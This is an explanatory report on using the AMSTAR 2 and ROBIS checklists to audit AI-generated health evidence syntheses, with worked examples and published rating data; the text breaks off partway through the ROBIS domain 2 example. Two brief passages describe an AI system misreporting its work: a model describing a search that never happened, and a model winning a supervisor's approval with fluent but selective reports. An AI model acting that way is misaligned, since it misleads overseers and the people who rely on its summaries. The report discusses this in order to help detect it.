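# AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS as checklists for auditing AI-produced evidence syntheses

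## What is being audited, and what the two tools were made for

AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS are the two instruments that methodologists currently recommend for appraising systematic reviews in health research. In a systematic review, researchers try to find, select, appraise and combine all the primary studies (original trials and observational studies) that meet stated criteria, using methods fixed in advance. A rater uses AMSTAR 2 to judge how well the researchers carried out the review, and ROBIS to judge how likely it is that flaws in the review have biased its result or conclusion.

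AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS were designed for reviews written by people. People now also ask AI systems what the research on a question shows, and receive anything from a few cited paragraphs to a full review. In this report, an AI synthesis is any answer, report or review in which an AI system did most of the searching, selecting and summarising of studies. An auditor applying either tool to an AI synthesis needs to know what the tool assumes, including what work it expects a review to involve.

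### The steps of a review, and how each can bias the result

A review begins with a question. For treatments, authors usually define it by population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). For example, a review might ask whether balance classes reduce falls in adults over 70, compared with usual care. Authors usually know some of the literature before they write the question. In *Starting a review*, a chapter in the handbook of Cochrane, a network that produces reviews, Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins (2024) warn that this knowledge can influence how authors define the question, which studies they treat as eligible and which comparisons they plan. A team that knows the classes failed in people over 85 could set an upper age limit of 84 and get a more favourable result without misreporting anything.

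The protocol guards against this. It is a dated plan, preferably public, that commits the authors to eligibility criteria, a search and an analysis before they know the findings. Without one, they can try many subgroups until one shows an effect, and the finished text won't reveal it. Whiting, Savović and colleagues (2016), in *ROBIS*, note that an assessor who has only the final report can hardly tell whether the authors set their criteria in advance or changed them later.

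The authors then search several bibliographic databases and trial registers, follow up reference lists and look for unpublished work. They need this breadth because positive findings are published more often and sooner than negative ones, a pattern called publication bias. A narrow search can therefore over-represent studies in which the treatment seems to work.

The next step is selection, in which at least two people independently screen the titles and abstracts, then judge the full texts of the studies that remain. A single tired or biased screener can drop an eligible study, and few readers will notice. *AMSTAR 2* (Shea, Reeves and colleagues, 2017) asks review authors to account for every study they exclude, because otherwise nobody knows which studies were left out or what difference that made.

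In data extraction, the authors copy the numbers out of each included study. One report may contain several estimates of the same effect, with different follow-up times or statistical adjustments, so the extractor has to choose among them and can pick one that favours a preferred answer. The extractor can also make mistakes. For example, entering a standard error as a standard deviation makes the study look far more precise than it was, which gives it too much weight in the synthesis.

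The authors also appraise each primary study for its own risk of bias. They check whether the groups were comparable at the start, whether the researchers measured outcomes the same way in both, and whether they reported all their analyses or only the agreeable ones. The reason for this step becomes clear in the synthesis that comes after it, which often takes the form of a meta-analysis, a weighted average of the study results. In the simplest version each study has an estimate *y* and a weight *w* equal to 1 divided by its squared standard error, and the pooled estimate is

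(*w*₁*y*₁ + *w*₂*y*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …).

Suppose a small trial finds no effect (a log risk ratio of 0, with a standard error of 0.20) and a large database study finds an apparent benefit (−0.30, with a standard error of 0.05). Their inverse-variance weights are 25 and 400, so the database study supplies 94% of the total weight. The pooled estimate is −0.28, which corresponds to a risk reduction of about 25%. If the database study found a benefit only because healthier people chose the treatment, the pooled estimate is biased too, even though it looks precise. Shea and colleagues say they revised their tool partly because large observational studies can dominate a pooled estimate in this way. Authors who summarise studies in words instead of pooling them can introduce a similar bias by choosing which studies to highlight.

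Review authors who did everything else properly can still go wrong in the last step, the conclusion. Kolaski, Logan and Ioannidis (2023), in *Guidance to Best Tools and Practices for Systematic Reviews*, list overstated results and under-reported harms among the common mistakes in reviews.

### Four properties that readers confuse

People speak loosely of the "quality" of a review, and may mean any of four things by it.

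Cochrane defines methodological quality as the extent to which authors conducted and reported their research to the highest possible standard. Under this definition, screening by one person is a fault even if that person made no errors. AMSTAR 2 covers methodological quality, including lapses whose effect on the findings is uncertain.

Risk of bias is a narrower concept. Bias is a systematic deviation of results or inferences from the truth, and methodologists speak of "risk" because they can usually see a flaw but not whether, or in which direction, it changed the result. ROBIS covers the risk of bias that arises in the review itself, not in the studies it includes. Whiting and colleagues point out that a review can be at low risk of bias even when all its primary studies are at high risk, provided the reviewers recognised the problem and accounted for it in their conclusions.

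Completeness of reporting is how fully a review describes what was done and found. The standard guideline is PRISMA, a 27-item checklist last updated by Page, McKenzie and colleagues (2021) in *The PRISMA 2020 statement*. Its developers say it should not be used to assess the conduct or methodological quality of a review. Yet when Østengaard, Korfitsen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISMA 2020 Is a Reporting Guideline for Systematic Reviews*, examined a random sample of 200 reviews that cited the guideline, 55.5% described using it for something other than reporting, typically as a guide to conducting the review. Only 20.5% clearly described the intended use, and the remaining 24% were ambiguous. Auditors of AI syntheses have particular reason to keep reporting and conduct apart, because a language model can write a methods section in the approved form whether or not the search it describes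 took place. Completeness of reporting also differs from recall, the share of all eligible primary studies that a synthesis found and included, because a review can thoroughly describe a search that missed many of those studies.

Certainty of the evidence describes the research literature more than the review. It is how confident one can be that an estimated effect is close to the true one, and most organisations rate it with a system called GRADE. Raters grade the certainty for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. They start from the type of study, then lower the rating for risk of bias, imprecision, inconsistency between studies, indirectness (the studies addressed a somewhat different question) or publication bias. They may raise it for observational studies, for instance if the effect is very large. Even a flawless review can find very low certainty because the trials are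 few and poor. Kolaski and colleagues report that most interventions and outcomes in medicine have low or very low certainty, so a confident conclusion may be a warning sign in a synthesis, and hesitancy should not count against it.

### Three kinds of AI synthesis

AI syntheses differ in how much of a review's work the system attempts and how much evidence of that work an auditor can obtain afterwards. Products vary and change quickly, so the descriptions below cover the usual case.

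The simplest kind is a chat answer with citations. Someone types a question, the system runs a handful of web searches, and it returns a few paragraphs with links. The answer has no protocol or stated eligibility criteria. The auditor has the text, the links and, if the interface displays them, the search queries. There is usually no record of the results that the system retrieved but did not use, so the auditor can check whether the cited studies support the sentences next to them but can learn very little about the studies that are missing.

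A "deep research" report comes from an agent, a system that plans and carries out many steps by itself. The agent searches repeatedly, opens documents, revises its plan and writes several pages with dozens of references. Users can often see a list of the sources it consulted or a running summary of its activity. These records provide more than a chat answer does, but they seldom include why the agent left out a particular study. They also may not distinguish articles the agent read in full from those where it read only the abstract.

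An end-to-end review pipeline imitates the steps of a systematic review in order. The user supplies a question and criteria. The software then searches bibliographic databases, a model screens each record, and another pass extracts data into a table. The system may also run a meta-analysis and draft the manuscript. Because each stage passes structured data to the next, a pipeline can save the search strings, the decision on every record and the stated reason for each exclusion, but whether the auditor receives those files depends on the developer.

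For all three, the auditor should separate the retrieval log from the model's own account of its methods. The software makes the log as it runs, recording the searches, the results they returned and the documents opened. The model's account comes from the same source as the conclusions and needs checking like the rest of the text. Existing reporting standards help only a little. Page and colleagues recommend that authors give details of any automation tools they used in selecting studies, collecting data and assessing risk of bias. They assume that human authors used a tool for part of the job and can vouch for the remainder.

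### Where the tools came from, and for whom

The original AMSTAR (A MeaSurement Tool to Assess systematic Reviews) grew out of dissatisfaction with earlier tools. In *Development of AMSTAR*, Shea, Grimshaw and colleagues (2007) counted more than 24 instruments for assessing reviews, most little used and several long and complicated. They assembled 37 questions, mainly from two older checklists, and two reviewers applied them to 151 reviews. Factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers vary together, reduced the questions to 11 components. A panel of 11 experts then met for a day and chose one question for each component.

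The developers intended AMSTAR for health professionals and policy makers who "do not necessarily have advanced training in epidemiology", and wanted it to be quick and reproducible. These users are the closest match to the non-expert raters an audit of AI syntheses might employ, though a hospital manager or a nurse has knowledge that a member of the public lacks.

ROBIS was designed for a different audience. Whiting and colleagues intended it for guideline developers, people writing overviews (reviews of reviews), and review authors who want to check their own work. They expect users to need knowledge of both the subject and the methods. The University of Bristol's *ROBIS tool* page still gives the same audience. The developers wanted an instrument for risk of bias alone, since existing ones mixed it with other aspects of quality. They judged that 46 of Cochrane's 80 expectations for conducting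 a review concerned bias, examined 40 earlier tools, and refined a draft through three rounds of structured consultation with experts.

AMSTAR 2 followed in 2017. By then, almost half of published reviews included non-randomised studies, which the first version did not equip raters to assess. Two of the developers, Barnaby Reeves and Beverley Shea, had also worked on ROBIS. The new tool has 16 items instead of 11, and Shea and colleagues acknowledge in the 2017 paper that some of the judgements are complex and may require advice on methods or subject matter. Two raters who had helped develop the tool took 15 to 32 minutes per review, excluding reading time, compared with 10 to 15 minutes for the original. The revision is therefore more detailed but somewhat less suited to the users AMSTAR was first made for. Kolaski and colleagues say that raters need training to appraise reviews accurately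 with either AMSTAR 2 or ROBIS.

AMSTAR 2 is for reviews of healthcare interventions. ROBIS also covers reviews of diagnosis, prognosis and the causes of disease, mainly within health care. An AI synthesis on school discipline or monetary policy falls outside the intended scope of both tools.

### The audit question

The question for an audit is whether a rater without expert training can tell, in a fixed number of minutes, if an AI synthesis is missing important primary studies and if its conclusion is slanted.

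A missing study is important if including it would change the direction, size or certainty of the answer. A conclusion leans if it departs systematically from what the eligible evidence supports. These faults are separate. A synthesis that misses half the eligible trials can still be about right if the missing trials resemble the ones it found, while missing a single large trial can make it wrong. An audit must also distinguish faulty syntheses from sound ones. A rater who marks every document "low confidence" will never pass a bad one, but the ratings will be useless because they are all the same.

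Neither tool answers the question directly. A rater examines the methods and infers from them what probably happened to the result, which is attractive because checking the result directly takes so much work. A person can read a ten-page report in half an hour, but finding out what it omits means repeating the search and the screening. Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues (2024) report in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the Cochrane handbook, that a full review is often published more than two years after its protocol. Omissions are also the fault that careful reading is least likely to reveal, because a missing trial gives the reader no faulty sentence to notice.

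The same difficulty arises wherever people supervise AI systems whose work takes much longer to check than to read. AI safety researchers use the term scalable oversight for the problem of detecting bad work when the supervisor has less time or skill than the task requires. If the supervisor approves whatever reads well, a system can win approval with fluent but selective reports, whether or not anyone intended it to. Evidence synthesis is convenient for studying this problem because, for many health questions, an expert team has already published a list of the eligible studies. An experimenter can compare a rater's verdict with that list, which serves as a reasonably good answer key.

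## How to rate a review with AMSTAR 2

A rater using AMSTAR 2 answers 16 questions about a review, then uses the answers to rate overall confidence in its results as high, moderate, low or critically low. The rater needs the full text, the supplementary files and any protocol. When an important decision depends on the review, Shea and colleagues recommend that raters first agree on how to apply the items to the review's topic, including which biases they expect. For a review of balance classes that includes observational studies, for example, raters might note that people who sign up for a class tend to be fitter than those who don't.

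"Yes" is always the favourable answer. Five items also allow "partial yes" for work that meets part of the standard, and three allow "no meta-analysis conducted". The original AMSTAR also had "cannot answer" and "not applicable", but the developers removed them. If a review doesn't mention whether two people screened the studies, the rater answers "no", even if two people did.

### The 16 items

The table condenses the checklist on the AMSTAR website. Heterogeneity is variation between study results beyond what chance would produce. Confounding occurs when a factor other than the intervention, such as fitness, differs between the groups in a study and affects the outcome. Grey literature is material outside the usual journals and books, such as theses and government reports. Y stands for yes, PY for partial yes, N for no and NM for no meta-analysis conducted.

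| Item | What the rater judges | Answers | What earns PY or Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do the question and inclusion criteria cover population, intervention, comparison and outcome? | Y, N | Y: all four |
| 2 (critical) | Did the authors fix their methods in advance and justify significant deviations? | Y, PY, N | PY: a written protocol with the question, search strategy, inclusion criteria and risk-of-bias assessment. Y: also registered, with a synthesis plan where appropriate, a plan for investigating heterogeneity, and reasons for any deviations |
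| 3 | Did they explain their choice of study designs? | Y, N | Y: a reason for including only randomised trials, only non-randomised studies, or both |
| 4 (critical) | Was the search comprehensive? | Y, PY, N | PY: at least two relevant databases, keywords or full strategy given, restrictions such as language justified. Y: also reference lists, trial registers, content experts, grey literature where relevant, and a search within 24 months of completion |
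| 5 | Did two people select the studies? | Y, N | Y: two people worked independently and reached consensus, or agreed on at least 80% of a sample before one did the rest |
| 6 | Did two people extract the data? | Y, N | Y: consensus between two people, or at least 80% agreement on a sample |
| 7 (critical) | Did the authors list the excluded studies and justify each exclusion? | Y, PY, N | PY: a list of all potentially relevant studies that they read in full and excluded. Y: also a reason for each |
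| 8 | Did they describe the included studies adequately? | Y, PY, N | PY: populations, interventions, comparators, outcomes and designs. Y: more detail, plus setting and length of follow-up |
| 9 (critical) | Did they use a satisfactory method to assess risk of bias in the primary studies? | Y, PY, N, separately for each design | Randomised trials: PY for concealment of allocation and blinding; Y for also covering the random sequence and selective reporting. Non-randomised studies: PY for confounding and selection bias; Y for also covering measurement and selective reporting |
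| 10 | Did they report who funded the primary studies? | Y, N | Y: funding for individual studies, or a statement that they looked and the studies did not report it |
| 11 (critical) | Were the methods of meta-analysis appropriate? | Y, N, NM, separately for each design | Both designs: a justification for pooling, and suitable weighting with adjustment for heterogeneity. Randomised trials: also an investigation of its causes. Non-randomised studies: also estimates adjusted for confounding (or a reason for using raw data) and a separate summary for each design |
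| 12 | Did they assess how bias in the primary studies affected the pooled result? | Y, N, NM | Y: only low-risk randomised trials, or analyses that test the effect of bias |
| 13 (critical) | Did they account for that bias when interpreting the results? | Y, N | Y: only low-risk randomised trials, or a discussion of the likely effect of bias |
| 14 | Did they explain any heterogeneity? | Y, N | Y: none of significance, or an investigation of its sources and a discussion of its effect |
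| 15 (critical) | Did they investigate publication bias? | Y, N, NM | Y: a graph or statistical test, and a discussion of how likely and how large the effect is |
| 16 | Did they report their own conflicts of interest? | Y, N | Y: they declared none, or described their funding and how they managed conflicts |

### Why seven of the items are critical

Shea and colleagues made seven items critical because they believe a flaw in any of them can undermine a review's validity. The choice rests on an expert panel's judgement, not on measurements of how much each flaw distorts results.

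Several of these items are also hard to apply consistently. Six methodologists, each with at least ten years' experience, worked through the tool together and found difficulties with every item except the first (De Santis and Matthias, 2023).

A missing protocol (item 2) makes it easier for authors to write the abstract around a chance finding. If balance classes have no effect and the authors test five independent outcomes at the 5% significance level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Registration gives readers independent evidence of what the authors planned. But some authors register a protocol shortly before they submit the finished review, and the instructions don't explain how to rate this. The instructions also don't define a "significant" deviation. De Santis and Matthias advise raters to read the protocol itself, since a statement that one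 existed doesn't show what it contained or whether the authors followed it.

An incomplete search (item 4) can change a review's result. Suppose there are ten equally large trials of balance classes. The five in the main databases found 20% fewer falls on average, and the five that appear only in trial registers found no difference. Authors who search only the databases will report a 20% reduction, when all ten trials together give about 11%. Their search can still earn "partial yes", which requires only two databases, a list of keywords and a justification for any restrictions. De Santis and Matthias object that keywords alone make a search harder to reproduce. They also found no definition of the content experts whom authors must consult for a "yes", so raters might disagree about whether a librarian on the author team counts.

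Item 7 covers studies that the review authors read in full and then rejected. These decisions can be borderline. For example, authors could reject an unfavourable trial because its classes were "not intensive enough", although their criteria set no minimum intensity. Listing the rejected studies lets readers see such decisions, though the list would still omit any study that the search never found. De Santis and Matthias find it unclear whether authors must give reasons only for rejecting studies they read in full or also for those they rejected earlier.

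Item 9 concerns biases that a review can inherit from its primary studies. In a randomised trial with concealed allocation, the person recruiting patients can't know which group the next one will join. Without concealment, the recruiter can steer frailer patients away from the classes, which will then seem to prevent falls. In observational studies the main worry is confounding. The rater must decide whether the review authors' appraisal method could detect such problems, but AMSTAR 2 does not prescribe a method for non-randomised studies. Shea and colleagues cite a review that found 86 tools for observational studies, with no clear favourite. If the review authors appraised their trials well and their observational studies badly, the rater has two answers, and De Santis and Matthias suggest using the worse one.

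Item 11 covers how the authors pooled the results. It requires separate summaries for randomised and non-randomised studies, which would have exposed the disagreement between the small trial and the large database study in the earlier meta-analysis example. Reviews that include non-randomised studies often fail this item. Li, Asemota and colleagues (2022), in *AMSTAR 2 appraisal of systematic reviews and meta-analyses*, rated 81 heart failure reviews from high-impact journals. Only one of the 56 reviews limited to randomised trials failed item 11, compared with seven of 13 limited to non-randomised studies and ten of 12 that included both. The item combines several requirements, and raters have no guidance on how to score a review that meets most but not all of them.

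Item 13 is critical because authors can appraise their primary studies properly and then ignore the findings. A review might show in a table that most of its trials had inadequate concealment and still conclude that balance classes "reduce falls by a quarter". But the item is easy to satisfy. In the heart failure sample, 88% of reviews passed it, while only 27% passed item 12, which requires an analysis of how bias affects the pooled result. De Santis and Matthias could not tell whether one general sentence is enough, or whether authors can discuss only the main outcome.

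The usual check for publication bias (item 15) is a funnel plot, a graph of each study's effect against its precision. Small studies should scatter evenly around the average, so a gap where small unfavourable studies should be suggests that they went unpublished. Small studies with poor methods can produce the same pattern. The plot needs at least ten studies, and even then a symmetrical result is only weak evidence against publication bias because the tests are insensitive. AMSTAR 2 still requires a graph or test for a "yes", however few studies the review includes. Li and colleagues found that most of the reviews failing this item had fewer than ten studies and reported no test. De Santis and Matthias mention a research team that instead answered "yes" if the reviewers had considered grey literature in their search.

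Shea and colleagues offer their list of critical items as a suggestion and ask users to settle any changes in advance. Items 4, 7 and 15 may not be critical when a review pools a known set of trials, such as those from an established research collaboration. Item 3 may become critical in a review of side effects that leaves out non-randomised studies, and item 14 in one that can't explain large differences between results. A rater can also contact the authors, whose reply may show that an apparent flaw was only an omission from the report.

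The non-critical items are also ambiguous. Item 3 is the most awkward, because authors who include only randomised trials rarely explain why. De Santis and Matthias cite several studies in which over 90% of reviews failed it. The checklist requires an explanation, but the longer guidance document accepts a rationale that the rater can find in the text. For item 5, raters don't know what to answer when two people screened the studies but the review doesn't mention consensus. Item 8 sets no threshold for "adequate detail". Item 12 is difficult to rate if every study is at high risk of bias, since there are no better studies to compare them with. Item 14 could refer to differences in patients and methods, or only to statistical variation in the results.

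De Santis and Matthias recommend that teams agree on their own written decision rules for answering ambiguous items before they start rating. They also recommend trying out the rules and publishing them with the ratings. These recommendations come from discussion among a small group, who say that whether the rules improve agreement between raters still needs to be tested.

### From 16 answers to one rating

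The overall rating depends on how many critical and non-critical items the review fails:

- High: no critical flaw and at most one non-critical weakness.
- Moderate: no critical flaw but more than one non-critical weakness.
- Low: one critical flaw, with or without non-critical weaknesses.
- Critically low: more than one critical flaw, with or without non-critical weaknesses.

A high rating means that the review summarises the available studies accurately and comprehensively, while a critically low rating means that readers should not rely on it for such a summary. Raters may move a review from moderate to low if it has many non-critical weaknesses, but the developers don't say how many.

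Shea and colleagues strongly advise against adding up the answers, because a total can hide a serious flaw. A review that meets every item except 9 would score 15 out of 16 but rate low under the rule, because its authors didn't properly check the primary studies for bias. A review that fails items 3, 10 and 16 would score 13 and rate moderate. Some researchers add up the answers anyway. *Digital Devices Use and Sleep in Adolescents*, for example, gave one point for each "yes" and calculated a total alongside the overall confidence rating.

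An invented review of 14 randomised trials of balance classes for people over 70 illustrates the rule. The authors defined all four parts of the question (item 1, yes). They posted a protocol on their university's website with everything needed for "partial yes", but never registered it (item 2, partial yes). They didn't explain why they included only randomised trials (item 3, no). They searched three databases in all languages and published the full strategy, but didn't search trial registers (item 4, partial yes). Two people selected the studies and extracted the data, reaching consensus each time (items 5 and 6, yes). A supplement lists 31 excluded studies with reasons (item 7, yes).

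The review outlines its trials but omits the length of follow-up (item 8, partial yes). The authors assessed all four sources of bias (item 9, yes) but did not report who funded the trials (item 10, no). They justified pooling, used a standard weighting method that allows for heterogeneity, and found that longer courses explained much of the variation (items 11 and 14, yes). They repeated the analysis without the high-risk trials and discussed how bias might have inflated the benefit (items 12 and 13, yes). They also discussed a funnel plot and declared no competing interests (items 15 and 16, yes).

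The raters had decided in advance that "partial yes" would not count as a weakness. The review therefore has no critical flaws and two non-critical weaknesses, items 3 and 10, so its rating is moderate. If the authors had given only the number of excluded studies, item 7 would be rated "no". The review would then have one critical flaw and drop to low, although its pooled estimate would be the same.

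| Version of the balance-class review | Critical flaws | Non-critical weaknesses | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | None | 3, 10 | Moderate |
| No list of excluded studies | 7 | 3, 10 | Low |
| As described, but "partial yes" counts as a weakness | 2, 4 | 3, 8, 10 | Critically low |

In the last row, only the raters' decision rule has changed, and the review's rating falls two levels. The published rule leaves this choice open, and teams handle it differently. *Effects of exercise and physical activity on circulating inflammaging- and immunosenescence-related biomarkers* counted only a "no" on a critical item as a critical flaw. *Role of probiotic supplementation in preventing ventilator-associated pneumonia among critically ill patients* was similarly lenient, rating one review high with a "partial yes" on items 2, 4 and 8 and a "no" on item 10. *Evaluating Immune-Inflammatory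 Indices for Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Disease* was stricter. It required a full "yes" on every critical item for a high or moderate rating, but a "no" on at least one for a low rating, so a review whose only shortfall on the critical items is a "partial yes" fits none of its four categories. The AMSTAR website can calculate a rating automatically, but De Santis and Matthias report that its results are not always consistent with the published tool.

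### Most reviews land at the bottom

The largest set of ratings here comes from *Exploring the methodological quality and risk of bias in 200 systematic reviews* (Lunny, Jain and colleagues, 2025). The researchers rated 62.5% of the reviews critically low, 10.5% low, 7.5% moderate and 19.5% high. Of the 68 Cochrane reviews, 38 were rated high and 14 moderate, compared with one high and one moderate among the other 132. The researchers deliberately included many Cochrane reviews, so a random sample of published reviews would probably have lower ratings overall.

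Smaller samples have similar results. Besides the heart failure reviews and the exercise reviews on ageing, the table includes reviews of interval training (*The Impact of High-Intensity Interval Training*), probiotics for irritable bowel syndrome (*Probiotics in Irritable Bowel Syndrome*) and acupuncture for swallowing problems after a stroke (Lan, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence Mapping, Certainty Appraisal, and Acupoint Prescription Pattern Mining of Acupuncture*).

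| Source | Reviews | High | Moderate | Low | Critically low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunny and colleagues | 200 | 39 | 15 | 21 | 125 |
| *The Impact of High-Intensity Interval Training* | 134 | 5 | 20 | 27 | 82 |
| Li and colleagues | 81 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 79 |
| Lan and colleagues | 45 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 36 |
| *Probiotics in Irritable Bowel Syndrome* | 27 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| *Effects of exercise and physical activity on circulating inflammaging- and immunosenescence-related biomarkers* | 21 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 11 |

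Critics call this a floor effect. If nearly every review is in the lowest class, the rating can't help anyone choose between them. Li and colleagues illustrate this with reviews from leading journals, cited 104 times on average. Two items account for much of the problem, as 95% of these reviews failed item 2 and 95% failed item 7. A review that fails both is rated critically low regardless of how it does on the other items, so the raters in *Different Approaches to Appraising Systematic Reviews of Digital Interventions* checked only those two items to identify critically low reviews. The floor effect is a practical problem for auditing AI syntheses because a chat answer with neither a protocol nor a list of excluded studies is rated critically low, whatever its other strengths.

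Li and colleagues also argue that the standard is unfair to older reviews. The tool appeared in 2017, and none of the 81 reviews had used it as a guide. PRISMA, which many authors followed, did not make registration compulsory or require a complete list of exclusions. Some of the failures may therefore reflect what authors were expected to report more than how they conducted their reviews.

One reply is that the standard is meant to be demanding and that authors can meet it. The Cochrane results support this, since 52 of the 68 reviews rated moderate or high. The tool clearly separates these reviews from the rest, partly because AMSTAR 2 and Cochrane's editorial rules share many requirements. However, Li and colleagues found that none of the nine Cochrane reviews in the heart failure sample reported a protocol, even though Cochrane requires one. Lunny and colleagues, who consulted public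 protocols, gave a pass on item 2 to every Cochrane review that included a meta-analysis. The two teams may have looked for protocols in different ways. A demanding standard may explain why so many reviews fail, but it doesn't help a reader choose between two that are both critically low. The 16 separate answers are more useful for that than the overall rating.

Another reply is that users can change the critical list, provided they say so. Lan and colleagues rated the same 45 reviews twice. When they stopped treating item 7 as critical, the number of reviews rated critically low fell from 36 to 10, while the number rated low rose from eight to 30 and the number rated moderate rose from one to five. Even then, two-thirds of the reviews were in a single class. Other teams have made similar changes. *Internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy for affective disorders, anxiety disorders and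 somatic conditions* used a critical list without the item on excluded studies, alongside the website's standard rating. The raters of the reviews on adolescent sleep replaced item 7 with item 8, the description of included studies. Item 8 is probably much easier to pass, since 83% of the heart failure reviews passed it and only 5% passed item 7.

A more thorough revision is *AMSTAR2-NNR*, an appendix to the *Nordic Nutrition Recommendations 2023* (2023). It reduces the 16 items to 14 by dropping item 3, on explaining study designs, and replacing items 12 and 13 with a single item on interpretation. A full "yes" for the search no longer requires trial registers, content experts or grey literature. The critical items, in the original numbering, are 2, 4, 9, 11, 13 and 15, so a missing list of excluded studies is now a non-critical weakness. "Partial yes" counts as "yes".

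The Nordic rule for the overall rating also differs from the original. A review with no critical flaws is rated high if it has at most two non-critical weaknesses and moderate if it has more. A review with one critical flaw is rated low if it has at most two non-critical weaknesses and critically low if it has more, which is stricter than the original. A review with two critical flaws is always rated critically low. The version of the balance-class review without a list of excluded studies has no critical flaws under these rules and two non-critical weaknesses, the missing list and the unreported funding, so it is rated high. The original tool rates it low.

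## How to judge a review with ROBIS, and when to prefer it

In a ROBIS assessment, the rater first checks whether the review is relevant (this step is optional), then looks for problems in how it was carried out, and finally rates the risk of bias in its conclusions as low, high or unclear. Unlike AMSTAR 2, ROBIS has no rule for converting answers into a rating, so the rater must decide how much each problem matters.

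### Phase 1: is the review relevant?

In phase 1, the rater compares the review's question with the question they want answered, called the target question. For a review of treatments, the rater compares the population, intervention, comparison and outcome, and records whether these match fully, partly or not at all. Whiting and colleagues give an example of a partial match: a target question about adults and a review limited to people over 60. For a diagnostic review, the rater compares the patients, the test, the condition, and the reference standard that establishes who has the condition.

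The first phase of ROBIS checks whether the review matches the rater's target question. The result doesn't count towards the risk of bias, since an unbiased review can still cover a different population from the one in that question. A rater with no target question skips this phase.

### Phase 2: the four domains

Phase 2 has 21 signalling questions in four domains. Each answer points toward or away from a concern about bias but doesn't settle the judgement. The table includes these questions and the three from phase 3. Its last column lists the matching AMSTAR 2 items according to *Similarities, reliability and gaps in assessing the quality of conduct* (Swierz, Storman and colleagues, 2021), which applied both tools to 101 reviews of nutrition and cancer prevention.

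| Domain | Question | Matching AMSTAR 2 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Eligibility criteria | 1.1 Did the authors keep to objectives and criteria set in advance? | 2 |
| | 1.2 Were the criteria appropriate for the question? | None |
| | 1.3 Were the criteria unambiguous? | 1 |
| | 1.4 Were restrictions on study characteristics appropriate (such as date, size, quality or outcomes)? | None |
| | 1.5 Were restrictions on sources appropriate (such as language, publication status or availability of data)? | None |
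| 2. Identification and selection | 2.1 Did the search cover suitable databases for published and unpublished reports? | 4 |
| | 2.2 Did the authors also use other methods to find reports? | 4 |
| | 2.3 Were the search terms likely to find as many eligible studies as possible? | 4 |
| | 2.4 Were search restrictions on date, format or language appropriate? | 4 |
| | 2.5 Did the authors try to minimise errors in selecting studies? | 5 |
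| 3. Data collection and appraisal | 3.1 Did they try to minimise errors in collecting data? | 6 |
| | 3.2 Did they give enough detail about the studies for readers to interpret the results? | 8 |
| | 3.3 Did they collect all relevant results? | None |
| | 3.4 Did they assess the studies' risk of bias with appropriate criteria? | 9 |
| | 3.5 Did they try to minimise errors in that assessment? | None |
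| 4. Synthesis and findings | 4.1 Did the synthesis include all the studies it should? | None |
| | 4.2 Did the authors report all planned analyses or explain departures? | None |
| | 4.3 Was the synthesis appropriate, given how similar the studies were? | 11 |
| | 4.4 Was heterogeneity minimal, or did the authors address it? | 11, 14 |
| | 4.5 Were the findings robust, for example in a funnel plot or sensitivity analysis? | 15 (partly) |
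| | 4.6 Were biases in the primary studies minimal, or did the authors address them? | 12, 13 |
| Phase 3 | A. Does the interpretation address all the concerns from phase 2? | Not compared |
| | B. Did the authors consider how relevant the studies were to their question? | Not compared |
| | C. Did they avoid emphasising results because they were statistically significant? | Not compared |

Published counts of ROBIS items differ. Swierz and colleagues count the 21 questions in phase 2. Other authors add questions A, B and C to make 24. Kolaski and colleagues count 29 because they also include the five judgements, one for each domain and one for the whole review.

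The possible answers are "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" and "no information". "Yes" is always favourable. "Probably" expresses how certain the rater is, so "probably yes" differs from AMSTAR 2's "partial yes", which means the review met part of the standard. Swierz and colleagues confuse the two, listing the ROBIS answers as "partial yes" and "partial no".

Raters should choose "no information" only when the review reports too little for them to judge. *A comparison of two assessment tools used in overviews of systematic reviews* (Perry, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) applied both tools to 31 reviews of complementary therapies for fibromyalgia and infant colic. The raters chose "no information" most often for questions 1.1 (23 reviews) and 4.2 (22 reviews). Both questions require comparing the finished review with its plan, and most of these reviews failed the AMSTAR 2 item on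 protocols.

The rater should take the domains in order, because the eligibility criteria determine what the search needed to find. Restrictions on eligibility can be acceptable in domain 1, and for questions 1.4 and 1.5 the rater has to decide whether they were right, whereas AMSTAR 2 item 3 only requires authors to explain their choice of study designs. For example, a review of falls that included only trials reporting the number of falls would lose any trial whose investigators counted falls but left out a disappointing result, even though the restriction sounds reasonable.

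Domain 2 covers whether the review missed eligible studies, and it sets no minimum number of databases. Whiting and colleagues expect a search to combine words from titles and abstracts with the subject headings that databases assign to articles. They acknowledge that a rater may struggle to judge a search without knowing both search methods and the topic. For example, a search for "balance training" could miss trials of tai chi, and a rater who didn't know that tai chi is often taught to prevent falls wouldn't notice.

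For domain 3, two people should collect the data and assess the studies' risk of bias, or one can do the work and the other check it. Question 3.3 concerns results that the review's authors could have obtained but didn't. For example, if a trial report gives its results only as a graph, they can ask the investigators for the numbers.

Domain 4 covers the synthesis, including whether it contains every study it should. A review can list a trial among its included studies and still omit it from the pooled estimate. Whiting and colleagues say that technical choices, such as the method of estimation, are unlikely to matter much, but mistakes can. One mistake is to average risk ratios directly instead of averaging their logarithms. Suppose one trial finds that balance classes halve the risk of falling (a risk ratio of 0.5) and another of equal weight finds that they double it (2.0). These results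 should cancel out, and averaging the logarithms gives a risk ratio of 1. Averaging the ratios directly gives 1.25, which makes the classes appear to cause falls.

Perry and colleagues found domain 4 the hardest to rate, especially for reviews without a meta-analysis. They consider the domain somewhat biased against reviews that summarise their studies in words.

### From answers to a level of concern

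After answering the questions in a domain, the rater judges the concern about bias as low, high or unclear, and records the evidence for that judgement. If every answer is "yes" or "probably yes", the concern can be low. Any "no" or "probably no" raises a potential concern, and the rater must decide how serious it is.

The balance-class review that AMSTAR 2 rated moderate can illustrate this. Suppose its 14 trials had 4,200 participants and found 22% fewer falls on average. The authors searched three databases but no trial registers, and they also checked reference lists. A rater might answer the questions in domain 2 as follows:

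- 2.1: probably no. The databases cover journals well, but registers are an important source of unpublished trials.
- 2.2: yes. The authors checked reference lists.
- 2.3: probably yes. They used subject headings and a wide range of terms, including "tai chi".
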